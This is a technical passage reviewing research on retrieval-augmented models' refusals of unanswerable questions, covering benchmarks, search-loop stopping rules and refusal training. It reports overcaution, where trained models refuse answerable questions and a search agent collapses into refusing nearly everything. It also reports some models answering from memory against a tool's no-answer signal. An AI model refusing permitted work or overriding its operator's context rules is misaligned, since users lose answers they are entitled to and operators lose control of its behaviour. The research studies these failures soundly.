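DeclineCraft, the Minecraft benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in October 2026, measures this risk. The system can search 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025, but not 170 pages created after that date. A language model wrote a short scenario from the older pages and added a question about a fact from either an older page (700 answerable questions) or a newer one (300 questions unanswerable from the searchable pages).

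The scenarios make the unanswerable questions harder. In one, a player is flying and wants to boost their speed, then asks about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added later. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that the scenario was based on. These passages were related to the question but useless for answering it. Without the scenarios, ten models correctly refused an average of 57.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.9%.

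A model might still have learned about the newer pages in training, so the researchers also asked the unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ends before any of the new pages appeared. It must have guessed from older game rules, so the other models' scores are no evidence that they had learned the new material.

The study covered 27 models. Thirteen of them can run with or without extended reasoning, which makes 40 configurations. Each configuration answered all the questions under three conditions: without retrieval, after one search that returned five passages, and with a loop that allowed up to two more rounds of searching. A refusal counted as correct only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the answer, without guessing or denying the question's premise.

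| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One search | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, correctly refused | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable, premise denied | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable, answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable, refused | 9.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Answerable, accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The first search improved answers and significantly raised the rate of correct refusals in 38 of the 40 configurations. The loop then significantly lowered that rate in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose more than most, from 73.9% to 76.9%, but its rate of correct refusals fell from 70.3% to 52.7%.

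The accuracy gain was small partly because the first search had already returned the passage the question was based on for 91.0% of the answerable questions. Operators whose first search misses that passage more often have more to gain from a second search.

The downside also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If 5% of users' questions were unanswerable, these averages would mean about eight more correct answers and five more guesses or premise denials per 1,000 questions. That is a poor balance where wrong answers do serious harm, but it is much less one-sided than in the benchmark's headline figures.

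### What may have gone wrong in the loop

GPT-OSS 120B's replies to the Sulfur Cube question show how extra passages can mislead a model. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Further searches returned a page about the Magma Cube, an older creature, and the model then replied that the Magma Cube is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and comes in three sizes.

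The design of the loop may also have contributed. After each of the first two searches, the model judged whether the context was sufficient and, if not, wrote up to five follow-up queries. The system added the new passages to the old ones, up to a maximum of 15. It had no check after the last search, and it never passed the earlier judgements to the step that wrote the answer. A model could therefore judge the context insufficient twice and then receive the ordinary answering prompt with a longer context.

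Thakur and colleagues did not isolate the cause, because the loop changed the queries, the number of passages and the prompting at once. A smaller comparison suggests that the extra text accounts for part of the drop. Eleven models correctly refused 56.8% of the unanswerable questions with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with the loop.

A more elaborate single search had a similar effect. When the researchers rewrote the query in several ways and used a second model to re-rank the results, the average rate of correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. The rate fell for all 12 models tested, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. A search that is better at finding related passages may also find more convincing ones that still don't contain the answer.

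#### Model size, release date and reasoning

Correct refusals after one search were not significantly associated with model size among the 20 open models, or with release date across all 27 models. Larger open models did answer more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60). Some recent families, especially Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next, often denied that the new items existed.

When models had no passages, extended reasoning lowered the rate of correct refusals by an average of 14 percentage points, and the drop was significant in eight of the 13 models. More than half of the lost refusals became premise denials. When models had passages from one search, the average effect of extended reasoning was close to zero.

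The findings on reasoning and release date depend on how the researchers scored premise denials. If a denial counted as a refusal, reasoning without retrieval would no longer lower the refusal rate, and newer models would look better than older ones. Repeated searching still did harm under that looser rule, lowering the average refusal rate from 70.2% to 63.9%.

All these results come from one wiki about one game, and language models wrote the questions, checked them and graded the replies. The grading seems sound, since the grader agreed with the majority of three people on 96% of 70 replies. It is less certain that the results apply to other collections, and the test did not include the strongest frontier models.

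### Why another study found that retrieval reduces refusals

A first search seems to have the opposite effect in results reported by Joren and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. The share fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

| | Thakur and colleagues | Joren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions behind the result | Unanswerable from the collection | Answerable |
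| Retrieved passages | Related, but without the answer | Often sufficient |
| Prompt used with passages | Refuse in set words if the answer is missing | End with "The answer is:" |
| Models | Mostly from 2025 and 2026 | From 2024 |
| Refusals after retrieval | Rose | Fell |

The questions probably explain most of the difference. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so it was sensible to refuse without current documents. FreshQA also lists web pages that support the answers, and these pages provided sufficient context for 77.4% of the questions. Many of the questions the model stopped refusing were therefore ones it could now answer. Thakur and colleagues also found that one search cut refusals on their answerable questions from 9.4% to 2.7%.

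The two studies also found similar refusal rates for questions with insufficient context. In Joren and colleagues' 115 hand-labelled cases, five models refused 50–73% of such questions, and DeclineCraft's rate was 56.4%.

But the questions can't explain everything, since Gemma gave wrong answers far more often with insufficient context than with none. The prompts may explain why this happened in one study and not the other. Joren and colleagues' published prompt for answering from search results requires a final answer and doesn't mention refusal, whereas Thakur and colleagues gave their models a sentence to use when the answer was missing. The models also differed, and neither group tested the other's prompt, so we don't know how much the prompts and the models each mattered.

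An operator can find out whether retrieved passages make a system lose good refusals by running the same unanswerable questions with and without passages. A fall in the overall refusal rate doesn't show this, because the lost refusals may have been needless.

### The over-searching study

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, which researchers at Apple published in January 2026, tests models that determine when to search. Half of its 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Some concern things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

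Nine models answered the questions without search and then with up to ten Wikipedia searches. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of 13.3 percentage points, and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%, a loss of 7 points. The paper reports these as relative changes of +24.0% and −12.8%.

Much of that loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell by more than half. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. For most models, then, having a search tool harmed abstention only slightly, much less than it improved their answers.

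The researchers also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini. The overall figure in the table averages accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones. The table also shows tokens used per correct response, counting each search as 500 tokens.

| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
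| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Overall accuracy peaked at three searches. Between no searches and 19, abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

One reason is that documents rarely say that something is unknown. The researchers used a model to sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when a search returned only documents indicating there was no answer, and 16–20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support one. But only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

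A handbook has the same gap, because it seldom includes a sentence like "This handbook does not cover contractors' leave." Its owner could add a page listing such exclusions, but the page would help only if the search found it. In the study, adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question increased abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because they ranked poorly in the results.

Unlike the contractor's question, most of these questions would remain unanswerable even if documents were added, and the best reply to the Georgia question is to ask which Georgia the user means. The results are therefore better evidence about the downsides of pointless searching than about gaps in a collection.

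*HopRefusalBench* comes closer to the multi-hop case by placing a defect at a chosen point in a chain of facts. Searching undid correct refusals more often than it corrected failed ones. Even Qwen3.5-397B, the only model whose overall result improved with search, lost a fifth of the correct refusals it had made without searching.

### Rules for stopping

A search loop needs rules that stop it before it wastes money or gives an answer that the retrieved text doesn't support. None of these studies tests the following rules together, but each rule addresses a failure that researchers have measured.

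#### Set a search budget

A maximum of three searches is a reasonable starting point. o4-mini did best with that limit, and *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Search-R1, a model trained to search. On 200 multi-hop questions, Search-R1's accuracy was 18.5% without search, 34.0% after one search, 43.0% after two, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four. Two may be enough for a handbook in which most rules fit in a single passage.

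The system can also stop early when searching has stalled. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes a controller that checks for two main signs of stalling: searches return few new documents, and each query closely resembles the last. It also measures how closely the query still resembles the user's question, to detect whether the search has drifted off topic. If the third search for contractors' leave returns the same pages as the second, a fourth is unlikely to help.

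#### Check sufficiency after every search

The check should compare all the passages with the user's original question, because passages can answer a follow-up query without answering the question itself. It should also run after the last search.

A separate checker is safer than relying on the agent to detect that it has enough information. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an agent that already had the decisive passage kept searching until its 20-round limit in 19 of 51 episodes.

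But repeated checks have a statistical drawback. The loop stops the first time the check accepts the context, so each round is another chance for a false acceptance. If a check wrongly accepts insufficient context with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in *n* rounds is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The best rater in Joren and colleagues' test wrongly accepted about 4 of 53 insufficient contexts, so *f*, the rate of wrong acceptance, is about 7.5%. If errors were independent, the chance of a wrong acceptance within three rounds of insufficient context would be about 21%. The true figure is probably lower because the rounds share passages, so a check that correctly rejects one round's context will tend to reject the next. Even so, an operator should choose the check's threshold by running the whole loop on held-out questions, not by testing single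 contexts.

In Luo's results, a small model trained to decide when Search-R1 should stop searching was right in about 91% of its stop decisions on validation data, but it made only 11. On 800 new questions, it ended the search early 69 times, and in 27 of those cases the passages gathered so far did not yield the correct answer. It reduced the number of searches by only 3.7%. All the questions were answerable, so the test doesn't show how such a model would affect refusals.

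#### Give the loop a way to refuse

Some loops always end in an answer. The one in *TASR* (2026) adds a passage per round and returns its fifth answer if no stopping rule has applied by then. But *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that runs a final check at the limit and can abstain if key parts of the question still lack support.

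The model also needs to be told that refusing is acceptable. In the over-searching study, an instruction that presented abstention as a valid response raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Search agents may need this instruction more than other models, because in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), agents trained only to give correct answers refused fewer than 2% of questions.

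If the last check fails, the system should pass that result to the generator as an instruction. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested how seven models react when the search tool reports that it has no answer. A direct instruction worked best, an explanation was second, and an empty list of results worked less well. A mild warning was useless. Among the models that complied, invented answers fell by 84% with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. Where the context-only rule applies, the operator should therefore have software send the refusal, so the generator can't override it.

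#### Include one search for exact words

A keyword search can return nothing, which makes missing information easier to recognise. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared an agent that used exact-word conditions with one that combined keyword and semantic search. After the researchers removed the supporting passages, the exact-word agent refused 82.8% of questions and the other refused 76.7%. The exact-word agent also invented answers less often (8.3% compared with 12.8%).

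Keyword search is a poor replacement for semantic search, though. With keyword search alone, 12 of the models in DeclineCraft correctly refused 59.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 54.7% for the mixture, but their accuracy on answerable questions was about four points lower. Keyword search is more useful as one step in the loop, with synonyms in the query, because a failed search for "contractor" is weak evidence that the information is missing if the handbook uses the term "external staff".

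When the loop ends without an answer, the system can make its refusal more useful by saying what it searched for. For example, it could say, "I searched the handbook for paid leave for contractors, freelancers and external staff, and found only the rule for employees. If your contract uses another term for your role, I can search for that."

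## Training the model to refuse

An operator can also try to reduce the generator's tendency to guess by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Unlike prompts, checks and extra searches, this changes the generator itself. It requires an open model, or a closed one whose owner offers fine-tuning as a service. Once the system is running, the fine-tuned model can refuse without extra model calls.

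Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse, with mixed results, and most other attempts have had mixed results too. The results depend largely on which cases the training data marks for refusal. Some methods mark questions that the model gets wrong. Others mark contexts that don't contain the answer, which is what a RAG system needs to learn to recognize.

### Imitating written examples

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to copy example replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary fine-tuning encourages guessing because it trains a model to answer every question, including those its earlier training did not cover. They first put each training question to the model and check its answer. They then end the training record with "I am sure" if the answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

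R-Tuning uses no retrieved passages. If an operator applied it to questions about the handbook, a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How many weeks of paid leave do the company's employees get? |
| Model's answer before training | Two weeks (wrong) |
| Text to learn | "Four weeks", then a fixed question about whether that is accurate, then "I am unsure" |

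Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the text in the record. The loss covers the answer and the statement of certainty, but not the question.

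The model therefore learns the right answer from the record and also learns to doubt it. In another version, the statement of uncertainty replaces the answer. Later studies that compare their methods with R-Tuning often train the model to write "I don't know" instead of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 to 17 points in three of four tests. With two smaller models, it ranged from 3.5 points worse to 2.3 points better. Part of R-Tuning's lead with the 13B model came from a weak baseline. On unfamiliar topics in one dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.1 with the 13B model and 78.1 with the 7B model.

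The method has a problem in RAG. The record above trains the model to express doubt about the employees' entitlement because the model couldn't state it correctly beforehand. In the live system, the prompt will usually contain the handbook passage, and the model should then answer confidently.

### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair shows the model a good reply and a bad one to the same prompt. In a method called Trust-Align, Song and colleagues trained models on 19,000 such pairs, all of them with retrieved passages. A record for the contractor's question could be:

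| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How many weeks of paid leave do contractors get? |
| Passages | Employees' leave, contractors' invoices, public holidays and two others |
| Preferred reply | "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results" |
| Rejected reply | "Contractors get four weeks of paid leave", citing the passage on employees |

The researchers paired about 10,000 questions from three public datasets with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. For the unanswerable cases, they chose passages that resembled the supporting ones but didn't answer the question. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by joining the reference facts and their citations, except in the unanswerable cases, where the preferred answer was a refusal.

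The rejected replies are mistakes a model actually made. Song and colleagues ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 70,000 cases, collected some 41,000 faulty replies and kept roughly the worst half. The faulty replies included 13,067 answers where the model should have refused and 8,786 refusals of questions it should have answered, so the pairs can discourage over-refusal as well as guessing.

The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses this loss for each pair:

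L = −log σ(β[log(π(r⁺)/π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻)/π₀(r⁻))])

Here *r*⁺ is the preferred reply and *r*⁻ is the rejected one. π is a reply's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

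The table shows how many questions three versions of Llama 3 8B answered. FRONT is an earlier training method that improves citations.

| Test set | Answerable questions | Answered after two worked examples in the prompt | Answered after FRONT | Answered after Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 1.5% | 99.1% | 56.4% |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 3.9% | 100% | 22.4% |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 0% | 99.5% | 15.5% |

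The prompted model refused almost every question and FRONT almost none, while Trust-Align refused close to the right share. A model could answer the right number of questions but still answer the wrong ones, so Song and colleagues also averaged two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. On ASQA, Trust-Align scored 65.5 and FRONT scored 41.6. Trust-Align also scored higher on ExpertQA, which the researchers kept out of training, with 67.1 to FRONT's 24.9.

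When the researchers removed the unanswerable cases from the training data, the model answered every question in ASQA. The pairs mattered less for refusal than these cases did. A version of Llama 3 8B with only supervised fine-tuning scored 66.1 on the same measure, slightly above the full method, though its citations were worse. An operator who mainly wants better refusals could therefore start with supervised examples, which are easier to prepare than pairs.

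### Scoring the model's own replies

Reinforcement learning, which Liang and colleagues used for Abstain-R1, scores the model's own replies, so nobody has to write example replies. Each training record contains only a question, its passages and a reference answer.

Suppose an employee with ten years' service asks how much paid leave they get. One passage grants four weeks and another adds a week after ten years, so the reference answer is five weeks. The model writes eight replies, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are refusals.

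Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above the mean for its group, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose a group has eight replies, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are refusals. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the mean is 0.25, and training discourages wrong answers and refusals equally. TruthRL scores a right answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The mean is then −0.25, so training makes refusals more likely and wrong answers less likely.

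| Reply | Number | Score, right or not | Advantage | TruthRL score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

Wei and colleagues' baseline scores wrong answers and refusals at −1 instead of 0. This doesn't change the advantages, because their formula depends only on the scores relative to one another.

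Training encourages refusals only when the group's mean reward is negative, meaning that wrong answers outnumber right ones. With four right answers, two wrong ones and two refusals, the mean would be +0.25 and training would discourage refusing. This is the λ rule with λ set to 1, applied during training. Wei and colleagues say that any group containing both a refusal and a right answer discourages refusing, but such a group encourages it if it has more wrong answers than right ones.

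The models were trained on CRAG, a set of questions for testing RAG. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when given retrieved passages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or not | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
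| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers than right-or-not scoring, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade-off unless a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The trade-off was slightly less favourable on the harder MuSiQue questions, which the models had not trained on. Right answers fell from 26.1% with right-or-not scoring to 15.0% with TruthRL, and wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

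Changing the score for a refusal changes how cautious the model becomes, because it moves the probability above which answering pays. Wei and colleagues tried three values:

| Score for a refusal | Probability above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

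Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. The next increase cut right answers by more than wrong ones, so it would suit only an operator with λ above about 1.7.

Training a model to refuse trivia questions can apparently also make it refuse completely different kinds of questions. This happened much less with TruthRL than with R-Tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the TruthRL model refused 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3%, though it had solved 83.0% before training.

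### Learning the limits of memory

In the example of the ten-year employee, training made refusals more likely even though the passages contain the answer. The model usually failed to combine the two passages, and TruthRL's scores depend only on how often the model's answers are right. Training can also discourage a refusal that the context-only rule requires. If the passages lack a fact that the model remembers, its answers will mostly be right and will score higher than refusals.

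The main objection to such rewards in RAG is that they can teach a model which questions it tends to get right, when the operator wants it to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. These two skills overlap if most right answers come from the passages, as they would with a private handbook, but they differ when the model trains on public facts, many of which it already knows, and then has to work with documents it has never seen.

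*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how refusal training affects a model that receives passages. The researchers sorted simple factual questions by whether the model could answer them from memory. They then asked the questions with ten irrelevant passages, and again with one supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones.

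Besides R-Tuning, the researchers tried training with passages in the prompt. One version used only irrelevant passages, with "I don't know" as the target when the model couldn't answer the question on its own. Another version added examples with supporting passages, where the target was always the answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Version | Refused questions it could answer from memory, all passages irrelevant | Refused questions, one passage supportive |
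|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 7.0% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 23.0% |
| Trained with both kinds of record | 2.0% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues call the refusals in the first column of figures over-refusals, but they are mistakes only if the system is allowed to answer from memory. Even so, the rise to 67.8% doesn't show that R-Tuning taught the model to recognise missing knowledge. Only 52.1% of its refusals were on questions it didn't know, compared with 50.5% for the original model, which is about what refusing at random would achieve.

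The last column matters under either rule because one of the passages contains the answer. The original model never refused these questions, but the version trained with irrelevant passages refused almost a quarter of them. Zhou and colleagues found that refusal-trained models tended to refuse questions they couldn't answer from memory, without using the passage that would have helped. In a system for answering questions about a company handbook, such a model would tend to refuse questions that require the handbook, which are the ones the company built the system to answer.

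Adding records with supporting passages cured this problem but nearly eliminated refusals. With ten irrelevant passages, that version refused only 6.0% of all questions.

Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the decision after training. Their method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to tell whether the answer comes from the model's memory or from the context. When the passages were irrelevant, the version trained on irrelevant passages had an over-refusal rate of 17.6% with this method, compared with 46.2% with a single threshold on uncertainty. The method needs repeated samples with and without passages, so it loses the advantage that makes training attractive, which is needing fewer model calls.

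### Rewarding a judgement of the evidence

A more direct answer to the objection is to reward the model for judging the context correctly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GRACE*, using datasets that mark which passages and sentences support each answer. They retrieved five passages per question in five ways, including keyword search, embedding search and random selection. For each method, they randomly assigned half the questions to a sufficient set and half to an insufficient set.

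If a question in the sufficient set lacked its supporting passages, those passages replaced the lowest-ranked ones. In the insufficient set, related but unhelpful passages replaced all the supporting ones. The number of passages stayed the same, so it gave nothing away. Two records for the employees' question might be:

| | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many weeks of paid leave do employees get? | Same |
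| Passages | Employees' leave rule and four others | Five related passages without the rule |
| Expected reply | The supporting sentence, then "four weeks" | A statement that the evidence is insufficient |

The two kinds of context are not strictly paired. Each question is randomly assigned one kind for each of the five retrieval methods, so it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the same kind all five times. Even when a question has both kinds, they come from different searches and may differ in more than the missing fact.

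Scoring proceeds in steps:

1. A reply in the wrong format scores 0, and one in the right format earns 0.5.
2. A correct judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient earns another 1 point. If the judgement is wrong, scoring stops.
3. If the evidence is sufficient, the reply earns more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

A model that remembers the answer gains nothing by claiming that an insufficient context supports it, because the wrong judgement stops the scoring at 0.5. But GRACE allows the model to add an answer from memory after warning that the evidence is insufficient. The reward ignores that answer, and the evaluation counts any reply containing the warning as a refusal, so some of these "refusals" are what other studies call hedges. An operator who applies the context-only rule would have to remove the answer from memory.

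The table compares each model before and after training. Before training, the models received a prompt with three worked examples, one of them a refusal. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

| Model and test | Answerable, right before | Answerable, right after | Unanswerable, refused before | Unanswerable, refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 78.8% | 74.3% | 42.2% | 74.9% |
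| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% | 70.1% | 30.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% | 91.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% | 88.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, training made both models refuse far more of the unanswerable questions while losing few right answers, which is better than simply becoming more cautious. Training worked less well for Llama on HotpotQA (last row). Before training, Llama refused most of the unanswerable questions but got few of the answerable ones right. Afterward it got many more right, but it also answered more than half of the questions it should have refused.

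The researchers' way of building contexts seems to have improved refusal only modestly. In a simpler version, sufficient contexts contained only supporting passages and insufficient ones only distracting passages. Qwen trained on that version refused 59.8% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, compared with 66.2% for the full method. The gap is 13 questions out of 204, and Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much results vary between runs. The full method improved evidence quotation more clearly, raising the overlap with the correct sentences from 45.4 to 70.4 out of 100.

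Training on both kinds of context addresses the objection in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will assess evidence well. Pairs of contexts that differ only in the key fact might work better, but these experiments did not test them.

### Collapse into refusing everything

Refusing is much easier than answering well, especially for a search agent, which may need several searches to find a good answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues trained search agents with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of just 0.05, an agent trained from scratch came to refuse 99.9% of questions.

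GRPO's formula helps explain how such a small reward could have this effect. Suppose an agent early in training produces seven wrong answers and one refusal. The mean score is 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.017, which gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65. A reward of 1 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. In every group without a right answer, training therefore pushes the agent strongly towards refusing. As it refuses more, it searches less and has fewer chances to learn how to answer.

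TruthRL did not collapse, even though its refusal reward is in effect ten times larger. Its scores of 1, 0 and −1 have the same effect in this formula as 1, 0.5 and 0. It probably avoided collapse because Llama could already answer nearly half of the CRAG questions when training began.

Zhang and colleagues' results support this. When they first taught the agent to search by having it imitate 5,000 worked examples, it refused between 24% and 44% of questions under fixed rewards of 0.2 to 0.8, with no collapse. The effect of adding unanswerable questions to the training data depended just as much on the starting point. With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent trained from scratch refused 52.2% of the test questions, compared with 1.8% for the agent that had first learned to search.

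Their remedy is to set the refusal reward separately for each question. They first measure how often an agent that hasn't learned to refuse answers the question correctly. If that rate is *p*, the starting reward for a refusal is

R = 1 − p^γ,

with *p* set to at least 0.05. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values favour answering. At γ = 0.2, a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time has a refusal reward of 0.02, and one it gets right 5% of the time has a reward of 0.45. Refusing and trying pay about the same when the agent succeeds 25% of the time.

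A second adjustment guards against collapse. If the agent refuses more often than its success rates suggest it should, the reward for refusing falls towards −1. Suppose it should refuse 30% of a batch but refuses 65%, which is halfway from 30% to 100%. A starting reward of 0.24 then moves halfway to −1, to −0.38, and the agent no longer gains by refusing. If the agent refuses too rarely, the reward rises.

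| Starting point | Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch | Set per question | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Search examples first | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Search examples first | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Search examples first | Set per question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

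The per-question reward prevented the collapse. After training on search examples, the model with this reward also answered more questions correctly than the model with a fixed reward of 0.2, and it was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. The table shows results for γ = 0.2, the best setting tried, so the advantage over the fixed reward may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

But the objection about memory also applies here, because the reward depends on the agent's past success and not on the evidence it finds. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could lead to more refusals on subjects that models handle badly, such as minority cultures. An agent could learn to avoid such a subject and keep refusing even after someone adds good documents about it.

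### Trained models on unfamiliar questions

Developers usually test a trained model on questions similar to its training data. Thakur and colleagues tested two released Trust-Align models on DeclineCraft, their Minecraft benchmark, and compared them with the Qwen2.5 models that Song and colleagues had trained to produce them. Each model received five passages from a single search. The attempt rates for the original Qwen2.5 models are calculated from their published accuracy.

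| Model | Unanswerable, correctly refused | Answerable, attempted | Answerable, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | About 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | About 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Training greatly increased correct refusals, but the models then declined more than half of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training shifted the models along the existing trade-off between refusing unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving it. Abstain-R1 showed the same trade-off. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off refused 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

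The trained models' refusals did little to filter out wrong answers. When Trust-Align 3B attempted an answerable question, its accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the original model. The answerable questions it refused were only slightly harder than average. The benchmark's other models averaged 65.7% on them and 68.5% on all the answerable questions. A model that judged its evidence well would have refused the questions it was going to get wrong, and its accuracy on the rest would have risen much more.

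The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because it trains models to answer only from the documents, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. But this difference can't explain most of the refusals, because the search usually returned the passage needed to answer an answerable question. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tendency to refuse in a test where the retrieved passages did contain the evidence. A released Trust-Align 7B model correctly answered only 24.3% of the answerable HotpotQA questions and refused 86.8% of the unanswerable ones.

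An operator should compare a trained model with the same model under a stricter prompt before paying for training. For example, the Abstain-R1 prompt template greatly raised Qwen2.5 3B's correct refusals without training. Trust-Align 3B correctly refused 13.6 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than that prompted model, but attempted 32.3 points fewer of the answerable ones.
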